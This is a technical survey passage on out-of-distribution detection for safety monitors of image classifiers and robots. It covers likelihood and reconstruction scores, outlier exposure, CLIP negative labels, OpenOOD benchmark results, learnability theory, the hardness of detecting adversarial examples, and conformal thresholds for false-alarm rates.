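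With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and false alarms on about 1% of in-distribution batches, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. This is a serious restriction for a monitor that must judge single frames. A bigger batch doesn't always help either. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the test caught only about 20% of batches of 150. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images almost the same likelihoods as the faces, so no threshold on likelihood could have separated the two.

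### Correcting for the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the likelihood mostly reflects background. In their clothing images, it correlated at 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels. They train a second density model of the same design on corrupted training data, in which they replace perhaps 10–20% of the values at random. The corruption destroys the objects and keeps the general statistics. The score is the difference

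log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and a low value marks an unfamiliar input. If both models treat the background alike, its contribution cancels.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set and house numbers as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1%. Ren and colleagues also built a harder test from bacterial DNA. The model learned ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and had to flag fragments from 60 classes discovered after 2016 as OOD. Plain likelihood reached 62.6%, partly because it depended on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, and the ratio reached 75.5%. The ratio did best in their comparison but still ranked about one in four pairs of known and new fragments wrongly. They also chose the amount of corruption using other OOD data, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10 for the house-number test.

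*Resultant* (2024) points out that the ratio is not guaranteed to help, because subtracting the background score widens the gap only if the background model also gives OOD inputs a higher average likelihood than ID inputs. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) avoids the second model by subtracting the size of the image file after ordinary compression instead. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains that this is also a likelihood ratio, in which the compressor stands in for the unknown OOD distribution.

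Kim and Yoon's own fix adds random noise to each input before the flow scores it, and adds more noise the less the input resembles stored training images. Noise raises entropy and so lowers likelihood, and unfamiliar inputs drop the most because they receive the most noise. The fix worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. In that case, the flow was measuring how much noise it received, while a separate network pretrained on ImageNet measured the resemblance.

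Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, fit the density model to the features of a pretrained network instead of to raw pixels. They report results comparable to those of the leading methods, which suggests that much of the problem comes from modeling raw pixels.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the input from that code. Developers train both to minimise the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, and the detector uses that difference as its score. The code is too short to hold everything, so the networks should learn to preserve only what training inputs have in common. In one experiment, this score triggers the brakes of a small robot.

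A toy autoencoder shows how reconstruction error can detect unusual inputs and how it can miss them. Suppose every training input is a pair of equal numbers between 1 and 3. The encoder stores their average, and the decoder outputs that average twice. The pair (2, 2) comes back unchanged. The pair (4, 0) comes back as (2, 2), with a squared error of 8, so the detector flags it. The pair (100, 100) is far from the training data, but it also comes back unchanged, so the detector misses it.

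Diffusion models, the usual basis of image generators, offer a more powerful version. During training, the network learns to estimate each clean image from a copy mixed with random noise. To score a new input, the detector adds noise to it, runs the network and measures how far the estimate is from the original, usually at several noise levels. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies this to states and actions in reinforcement learning and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data.

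Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove in *DUO* that this error can also be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. In a one-dimensional version of their argument, the training data lies only at −1 and +1. Heavy noise hides which of the two values an input came from, so the network minimizes its expected error by guessing close to 0. Both training values then have a squared error of about 1, while an unfamiliar input at 0 has almost none. With less noise, the original value is easier to identify, and the unfamiliar input has the larger error, as usual.

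Their detector adds a second measurement, the sensitivity of the network's internal features to small changes in the noisy input. In the example, the estimate changes fastest near 0, where a slight change in the input makes one training value more likely than the other. DUO uses ID data to put both measurements on a common scale, then takes their weighted average. Javid and colleagues compared it with older detectors on 12 pairs of image sets, and the table shows some of the results. Times are for one image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

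| Detector | Mean AUROC, 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 58.4% | 54.5% | 48.0% | – |
| Typicality test | 70.1% | 71.4% | 53.8% | – |
| DDPM-OOD (reconstruction) | 81.7% | 94.4% | 46.2% | 3.62 |
| EigenScore (uncertainty of the estimate) | 83.8% | 81.0% | 64.2% | 9.48 |
| DUO | 89.7% | 98.6% | 65.7% | 0.28 |

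The first set in each pair is the training set. Correcting the diffusion likelihood for image complexity slightly lowered its mean AUROC, to 57.6%. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, even DUO scored below the 79.2% that Yang and colleagues measured for an ordinary classifier's energy score, although the two experiments used different networks. These detectors don't use class labels, which seem to help most when unfamiliar images closely resemble familiar ones.

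Robots can apply the same models to planned movements. The controller in *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025) samples several movements for a robot hand from a diffusion model and averages their estimated likelihoods. If the average is below a threshold, the controller switches to recovery, because the model is unlikely to find a useful movement from the hand's current state.

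### Outlier exposure

All these models have to infer what is unfamiliar from familiar data alone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead show the classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs and train it to be unsure about them. For a classifier with *k* classes, the loss is

E_ID[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_outlier[−(1/k) Σⱼ log pⱼ(x′)]

The first term is the ordinary loss, which is low when the correct class *y* gets a high probability. The second is smallest when all the classes get the same probability on an outlier x′. With three classes, the logits (4, 1, 0) give the confident output (0.94, 0.05, 0.02), which has an outlier loss of 2.40, while an even split has a loss of 1.10. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. At run time the detector still uses the largest softmax probability as its score, so it needs no extra computation.

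For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the CIFAR images from it. In tests on other OOD sets, with the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images, false alarms on ID images fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, but only from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy barely changed, though Li and colleagues later found that the method reduced accuracy.

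The training outliers need not resemble the inputs that turn up later. Training a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers made it better at detecting emojis. Variety matters more, since a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers came from CIFAR-10, whereas 50,000 images from the large web collection worked almost as well as many more. However, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found random natural images uninformative for detecting subtle manufacturing defects, presumably because a scratched part looks far more like a good part than like anything in such a collection.

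Density models can learn from outliers too. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a version of PixelCNN to give outliers a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images by a fixed margin. This raised its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 15.8% to 75.8%. But at the threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers, it still raised false alarms on 87% of the CIFAR-10 images.

### A "none of these" class and synthetic outliers

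A classifier can also have an extra output for "none of these". Developers label the outliers as class k + 1, train as usual and treat a high probability for that class as an alarm. Training fixes the boundary of the extra class only where there are outliers, so an input that resembles neither the outliers nor the known classes can fall on either side. Hendrycks and colleagues found this design less effective than training the classifier to spread its probability evenly across the known classes when given an outlier.

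Ren and colleagues filled the extra class with corrupted copies of the training data. Compared with the ordinary softmax score, this raised the AUROC from 73.4% to 87.7% for distinguishing images of clothing from digits, but only from 63.4% to 65.2% on bacterial DNA. The gain on DNA may have been smaller because random corruption resembles a new species much less than it resembles a damaged image.

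Synthetic outliers spare developers from collecting real ones, but the classifier may learn artefacts of how they were generated. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images as outliers, the network memorised the noise and detected other OOD images no better than before. A generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones, can make outliers close to the known classes. In Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC was 88.1% without outliers, 89.6% with GAN images and 97.2% after further training on real outliers. They ran the GAN method with fixed settings, whereas its inventors tuned it for each OOD set, so the comparison is less favourable to the method than the original results.

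### Comparing images with names

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for text. Training gives matching images and captions similar embeddings. To build a detector, an engineer writes a phrase such as "This is a dog" for each known class and computes the similarity between each phrase's embedding and that of a new image. Softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and the detector treats the image as familiar if the largest probability exceeds a threshold. *NegRefine* (2025) describes this procedure. The engineer needs only the class names, not training images.

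Softmax causes the same trouble here as in a classifier. Suppose the known classes are dog and cat, and a photograph of a tractor has similarities of 0.18 and 0.16. If the method multiplies similarities by κ = 100, the tractor is a dog with probability 0.88. A method called NegLabel adds negative labels, names for things outside the known classes, and asks what share of the total goes to the known names:

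Σ_known exp(κs) / (Σ_known exp(κs) + Σ_negative exp(κs))

If "farm vehicle" is among the negative labels and has a similarity of 0.24, the share of the known names drops to about 0.3%, and the detector flags the image.

These detectors depend on the choice of names, as earlier ones depended on the choice of outliers. NegLabel searches a large body of text for words whose embeddings are far from those of the known class names. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) argues against choosing names by comparing text with text, because the detector later compares images with text. *NegAS* (2026), which detects objects within images, uses a language model to generate candidate names and drops those too close to known classes, such as "school bus" and "sofa". This prevents false alarms on familiar objects, but it also removes the names most likely to match a near-OOD input.

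CLIP detectors also change the meaning of "out-of-distribution". An image is OOD if it belongs to none of the listed classes, even if CLIP's pretraining data included thousands of similar images. The landing camera's foggy runway would count as in-distribution because it is still a runway. If a benchmark's "unknown" classes are common on the internet, a high score may only show that the detector can identify familiar objects, such as tractors, that are not on the list. That ability is useful in a system that encounters everyday objects, but the score is weak evidence of how well the detector handles objects that were also absent from CLIP's pretraining data.

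Hendrycks and colleagues could remove overlapping images from their outliers because they had access to the collection. A developer who downloads a pretrained model often cannot check which images it was trained on. The same uncertainty applies to density models built on pretrained features, including Ding and colleagues'. A stricter test would use images that cannot have been in the pretraining data, such as photographs of an unreleased product.

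## How well detectors work, and what limits them

For years, researchers tested OOD detectors on different data sets, which made their results hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found no consistent set of test images across them. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, runs about 40 methods under the same conditions. It dates from 2023 and there are newer scores, but its results are a useful baseline.

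### The OpenOOD benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 uses four sets of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. It pairs each set with a near-OOD group and a far-OOD group. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a division by content, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how hard they were to detect, which means that "near" on ImageNet partly means "hard". The near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images.

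They also removed OOD images that actually showed a familiar class, and left out some popular older test sets because a detector could score well on them by reacting to obvious processing artefacts in the images.

The table shows AUROC in per cent for nine scores that need no retraining. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
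|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the full results as "no single winner". ASH comes first in both ImageNet columns and last in both CIFAR-10 columns. On near-OOD images, the nearest-neighbour score is best for CIFAR-10 but second worst for ImageNet. An engineer with a different network and different images therefore can't assume that the top method in the table will work best.

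Detectors have also improved more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. On ImageNet, switching from softmax to ASH reduces the share of far-OOD pairs in the wrong order from about 15% to 4%, but the share of near-OOD pairs only from 24% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images.

Changing how the network is trained helped more with near-OOD images. AugMix, which trains the network on altered and blended copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD result to 82.2%, the highest in the benchmark. This may be because varied training images make a network rely less on incidental patterns, which OOD images can also contain.

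Outlier exposure reached 88.3% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, while the best method without retraining reached 81.1%. However, its training outliers closely resembled one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images it reached 81.4%, and several methods that used no outliers did better.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions

The standard test covers only semantic shift. The full-spectrum version of OpenOOD adds images with covariate shift, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, to the in-distribution set, so flagging one counts as an error. These images come from three collections: one with noise, blur and other corruptions, one with changes of artistic style, and one of new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's collection process.

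Most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. Softmax fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result, 69.7%, came from training a network with AugMix and scoring inputs by comparing their features with stored patterns for each class.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should ignore these changes because a person would still recognise the dog. This is reasonable if the classifier also classifies it correctly, but the ResNet-50's accuracy was 54% on the enlarged set of familiar images, compared with 76% on the ordinary ones. Some of the alarms counted as errors in the test would have stopped a wrong answer, so the full-spectrum result understates the value of a detector meant to prevent mistakes.

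### Newer scores and other networks

Yang and colleagues reported ASH's failure on a vision transformer in 2026, in a comparison published with their score CORE. The table gives the average AUROC over eight OOD sets for that transformer (ViT-B), a second one (Swin-B) and a ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. These averages are not directly comparable with the figures in the previous table because they combine near-OOD and far-OOD sets, some of which are not in OpenOOD v1.5.

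| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Energy | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length 1 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| ViM | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 |
| ReAct | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| ASH | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| CORE | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |

Softmax varies by about 6 points across the three networks, Mahalanobis by 24 and ASH by 47. Averages over the networks hide the risk that a detector will do much worse on one network than on another. The older logit-based scores rarely rank first, but their performance doesn't drop drastically when the network changes.

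On Swin-B, CORE reached 83.1% on SSB-hard and 90.9% on NINCO, the two near-OOD sets that OpenOOD also uses, while the energy score reached 79.1% and 84.4%. On average, energy on Swin-B did better than any score on the benchmark's ResNet-50 trained without AugMix, although differences between the two test procedures may account for part of this. These results come from CORE's inventors. Most scores that need training images received only about 1% of them, which suits CORE better than some of its rivals. With the whole training set, the scaled Mahalanobis score came within 0.3 points of CORE on ViT-B.

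### Whether the scores answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas will not fix these failures. A distance score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, and a logit score measures how unsure the network is about which known class to choose. An input can come from a different distribution even when its features lie close to those of the training images and the network is confident about its class.

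A ResNet-18 learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. Its training had not required features that separate cats from dogs, and the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

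To find out how far this problem extends to larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of labelled ID and OOD images. Detectors in use have no labelled examples of the OOD inputs they will receive, so Li and colleagues treat the oracle's AUROC on new images as a proxy for the best that any score computed from those features could achieve. They call the shortfall from 100% irreducible error. With four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the oracle could not clearly separate ID images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other ImageNet classes.

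The Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, mostly because it uses every direction in the features. If only a few directions distinguish the OOD images, ordinary variation in the others hides the difference. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to pick the most useful directions, which raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer could not have chosen them in advance.

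Logit scores missed most OOD images when Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. The softmax score wrongly accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average, and the largest logit, entropy and energy each accepted more than 60%. The networks often gave striped textures confident labels. They also had low confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and the logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

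One language test gave BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, sentence pairs written from image captions. At the same 95% setting, the logit scores failed to flag about 95% of these pairs. This is less worrying than it looks, because the pairs pose the same task with the same three possible answers, and any pair that BART judged correctly would need no handover.

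### Remedies and their costs

Li and colleagues also point out that disagreement between models shrinks as the training data grow. With unlimited ID data, the plausible models would agree even on inputs unlike anything in training. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. A large network may never have enough data to reach full agreement, but a detector should not get worse at recognizing unfamiliar inputs when it is trained on more familiar ones.

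An extra class for "none of these" worked only when later unfamiliar inputs resembled the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by more than 10 points under covariate shift. The shifted images included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of the same classes from other collections. Training a monitor this way may therefore cause some of the failures it is meant to catch. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fall only from 95.1% to 94.6%, so a developer who checks only those images could miss most of the damage.

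Even a perfect density model of familiar inputs can fall short of the best possible detector, because it doesn't account for where unfamiliar inputs are likely to fall. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The model scores each input by its distance from 0, so it treats −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be OOD. This gives an AUROC of about 86%, while ranking inputs from lowest to highest value gives 92%, the highest possible in this example.

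Choosing the second ranking requires knowing that the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right. In general, the best score is the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), and a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues found the same conflict in practice. Their density model of ResNet-50's features became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD as they made it fit ImageNet worse.

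### How much the criticism proves

Ordinary classifier training gives no guarantee of detecting a new class, as Li and colleagues argue, but how often detection fails depends on the network and the inputs. A network that only has to separate cats from airplanes and trucks can do so using very few of a cat's features. One with 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, has to learn much finer distinctions. This is one reason an ImageNet network can detect most far-OOD images while a three-class network can't distinguish a dog from a cat.

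The oracle results also leave room for better scores. The largest network Li and colleagues tested was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained without labels on an internet-scale collection of images. Its irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%. That is a serious limit for a safety monitor, but a score with an error only slightly higher would be a large improvement on today's scores. The best existing score performed well below the oracle, so it left much of the useful information in the features unused. The limit is also approximate, because the oracle draws only a flat boundary and uses only one layer, whereas the full method of Lee and colleagues combines several.

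CORE supports this more hopeful reading. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the component that compares directions, used alone, had an average AUROC 2 to 4 points higher than energy on all three ImageNet networks. The networks had therefore kept some information about whether an image belonged to the predicted class that their logits did not show.

Larger training sets also help. Zhang and colleagues added a simple classifier to a smaller DINOv2 network, and it beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size in every detection test. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally improves detection, but they noticed that results on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is where ImageNet-OOD's images come from. As with CLIP, these networks may score well only because the images were not new to them.

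### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

Researchers have also asked whether any method could guarantee detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on ID data, gets as close as desired to the best detector available to it as the training set grows. The algorithm must do this at a rate fixed in advance for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

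No detector can perfectly separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs if the two can overlap. Suppose that 10% of a system's familiar images are blurry, and that some unfamiliar objects produce the same blurry images. The developers have to choose between accepting blurry images, which lets those unfamiliar objects through, and rejecting them, which also rejects 10% of the familiar images.

- At one site, no unfamiliar objects ever appear. Accepting blurry images is right every time, and rejecting them is wrong for 10% of all inputs.
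- At another site, 90% of inputs are unfamiliar objects that look like the blurry images. Accepting them is wrong for 90% of all inputs, and rejecting them is wrong for only 1%.

The training data are the same for both sites because they contain only familiar images. Any algorithm therefore produces the same detector for both, and that detector is badly wrong at one of them. More training images don't help, since they carry no information about what else will arrive.

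Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an input in a gap could be either unfamiliar or a familiar one that the training set missed. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in this general setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a large enough sample includes every familiar input, and the detector can reject the rest. Digital images are finite in number, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, which is too many to collect.

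Fang and colleagues get better results under narrower assumptions. They give an exact condition for when detection is learnable if the developer faces a limited number of possible ID distributions. They conclude that it is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data, which is consistent with detectors' better benchmark results on far-OOD inputs. They also conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

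Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detection "works reasonably well in practice". They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must suffice for all the cases considered, from non-uniform learnability, where the required number of examples can vary from case to case. They show that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. Enough data will eventually produce a good detector in these cases, but the amount may depend on facts about the inputs that an engineer doesn't know.

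### Inputs chosen by an attacker

None of the tests so far use inputs designed to defeat the detector. An attacker can create such an input, called an adversarial example, by searching for a small change to a familiar input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Detecting adversarial examples seems easier than classifying them correctly, because the system only has to flag that something is wrong.

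Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the advantage is small. Suppose a detector handles every change up to a distance ε. It accepts the original input and labels it correctly, and for any changed version within ε it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that gives the correct label for every change up to ε/2:

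1. The classifier receives a changed input and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of the changed one until it finds an input that the detector accepts. It uses that input's label.

The search always succeeds because the original input is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector never accepts an input with a wrong label within that distance, so the label must be correct.

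Error-correcting codes follow the same logic. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group but correct only one.

The word "nearly" in the title refers to the halved distance and to the search, which requires too much computation to be practical for a neural network. Tramèr's classifier is therefore useful for checking claims about detectors but not for deployment. It needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence he cites suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power.

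When Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, the best classifiers for CIFAR-10 trained without extra data withstood changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value on about 79% of images. A claim that a detector reached 90% for changes of up to 8/255 would imply a classifier that reached 90% at 4/255, far beyond anything researchers had built. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied such a breakthrough, though none of the papers reported one. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

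The proof concerns small changes to familiar inputs, so it does not limit the detection of fog or a new kind of vehicle. But it means that good results on natural OOD images are not evidence of protection against an attacker. Zhang and colleagues warn that a detector can give an attacker another component to target.

Tramèr's definition also counts every alarm on a changed input as a success for the detector. This makes sense when an alarm only discards an image. If the alarm stops a vehicle or summons a human, an attacker may want to trigger it, and even a detector that meets the definition perfectly offers no protection against this attack.

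## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Developers usually choose a monitor's threshold by hand, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026). A high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but doesn't mean it is easy to find, as Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all ordinary inputs.

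### Two meanings of FPR@95

Many papers also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold that classifies 95% of positive inputs correctly. It is the share of negative inputs misclassified as positive. Authors disagree about whether "positive" means in-distribution or out-of-distribution, so the same name covers two different measurements.

When ID inputs are the positive class, FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor misses at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. If OOD inputs are the positive class instead, the threshold is set to catch 95% of them, and FPR@95 becomes the share of ID inputs that raise false alarms. ODIN's 4.3% on CIFAR-10 is a miss rate, while the 9.5% for outlier exposure is a false-alarm rate, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

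The difference can be large even for a single detector. Suppose its scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar inputs, and one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for unfamiliar inputs. Its AUROC is then 91%.

| Rule for the threshold | Threshold | False alarms on ID inputs | Misses on OOD inputs | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of ID inputs | 1.64 | 5% | 25% | 25% |
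| Catch 95% of OOD inputs | −0.29 | 61% | 5% | 61% |

An operator who reads "FPR@95 = 25%" should expect one ordinary input in 20 to raise an alarm and a quarter of unfamiliar inputs to get through. If the figure is "61%", the operator should expect alarms on most ordinary inputs. Developers can set the top row's threshold using ordinary inputs alone. Setting the bottom row's threshold requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, and the unfamiliar inputs that turn up in use may score differently from those examples.

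Dang and colleagues describe a variant that sets the threshold to accept 95% of the network's correct predictions, then counts how many wrong predictions are also accepted. This is closer to what an operator needs because it counts missed errors rather than missed unfamiliar inputs.

### Rare events and frequent decisions

None of these figures takes account of how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is OOD, and a monitor catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A million inputs then include 100 OOD inputs, which produce 95 correct alarms, and 999,900 familiar ones, which produce 49,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

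95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2%

or about 1 in 530. Catching all 100 OOD inputs would barely change this. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

The false discovery proportion is the share of alarms that are false. Some methods limit it directly when sorting a whole batch of cases. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives an upper bound on this proportion that holds for every threshold at once, so a reviewer can look at the results before choosing a threshold. This approach could suit a day's medical scans better than a vehicle's monitor, which has to judge each frame as it arrives.

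A vehicle monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 3.6 million in 100 hours of operation. To average one false alarm per 100 hours, it needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 3.6 million decisions. At a rate of 5%, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

The figure of 3 in 10 million is only a rough bound, because consecutive frames are correlated. An odd shadow that stays in view for two seconds can trigger 20 alarms in a row but interrupt the operator only once. If every false alarm lasted that long, the monitor could flag 20 times as many frames, about 6 in a million, and still interrupt the operator once per 100 hours.

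### Thresholds from ranks

Conformal prediction replaces the hand-picked threshold with one that has a known false-alarm rate. Developers compute scores for a calibration set of *n* familiar inputs that they did not use for training.

Suppose n = 99 and a new familiar input arrives. The method assumes that the 99 calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has exactly a 5% chance of being among the five highest. This is also the probability that a monitor will flag a familiar input if it raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the fifth-highest calibration score.

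For any target rate α, the threshold is the k-th highest calibration score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, and

P(alarm on a familiar input) = k / (n + 1) ≤ α

An equivalent rule uses a p-value, which is the share of the n + 1 scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is α or less. Ranks also work for other scores. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) applies them to a robot's failure scores, and the robot planner KnowNo uses them to decide when to ask a person for help.

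*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tested the rule on artificial data with 250 to 2,500 calibration points. For targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the observed false-alarm rates were 0.6–1.1%, 4.9–5.2% and 9.9–10.4%. Rates slightly above the target are consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration sets. For a 5% target, the standard deviation of the true rate across calibration sets is about 2 percentage points with 99 calibration points and 0.7 with 999.

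The size of the calibration set also limits how low the false-alarm rate can be set. The highest rank-based threshold is the highest calibration score, and with n calibration points, a new in-distribution input exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1). With 99 points, a rank-based threshold therefore can't support a false-alarm rate below 1%, except by never raising an alarm. The randomized p-value in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) can go below this limit, but it does so by randomly ignoring some inputs that score higher than the whole calibration set, which are the ones a safety monitor should flag first.

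A rate of 1 in 3.6 million therefore needs about 3.6 million calibration frames. Recording ten frames a second would supply them in 100 hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Using one frame every half-second would take 500 hours, and frames from the same drive would still share the same weather and roads. For their fixed thresholds, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used only one randomly chosen sample from each recorded run. This keeps the samples independent but makes the calibration set no larger than the number of runs.

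### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not misses on unfamiliar data, because its derivation doesn't use unfamiliar data. A detector that scored every input at random would still satisfy it. With a 5% false-alarm target, that detector would flag 5% of familiar inputs and just 5% of unfamiliar ones.

The bound is also an average over all familiar inputs. Suppose a tenth of a car's familiar images come from night driving. A monitor that raises false alarms on 2% of daytime images and 32% of night images still meets a 5% target, but someone who drives mostly at night would find it unusable. Separate calibration sets for day and night would fix this, if developers know in advance which conditions matter.

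The guarantee can fail if developers change the network after calibration or calibrate on its training images, because new inputs then differ systematically from the calibration set. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) sets the threshold by a rule of thumb during training and calibrates again once the network is fixed, and only the final calibration has a formal guarantee.

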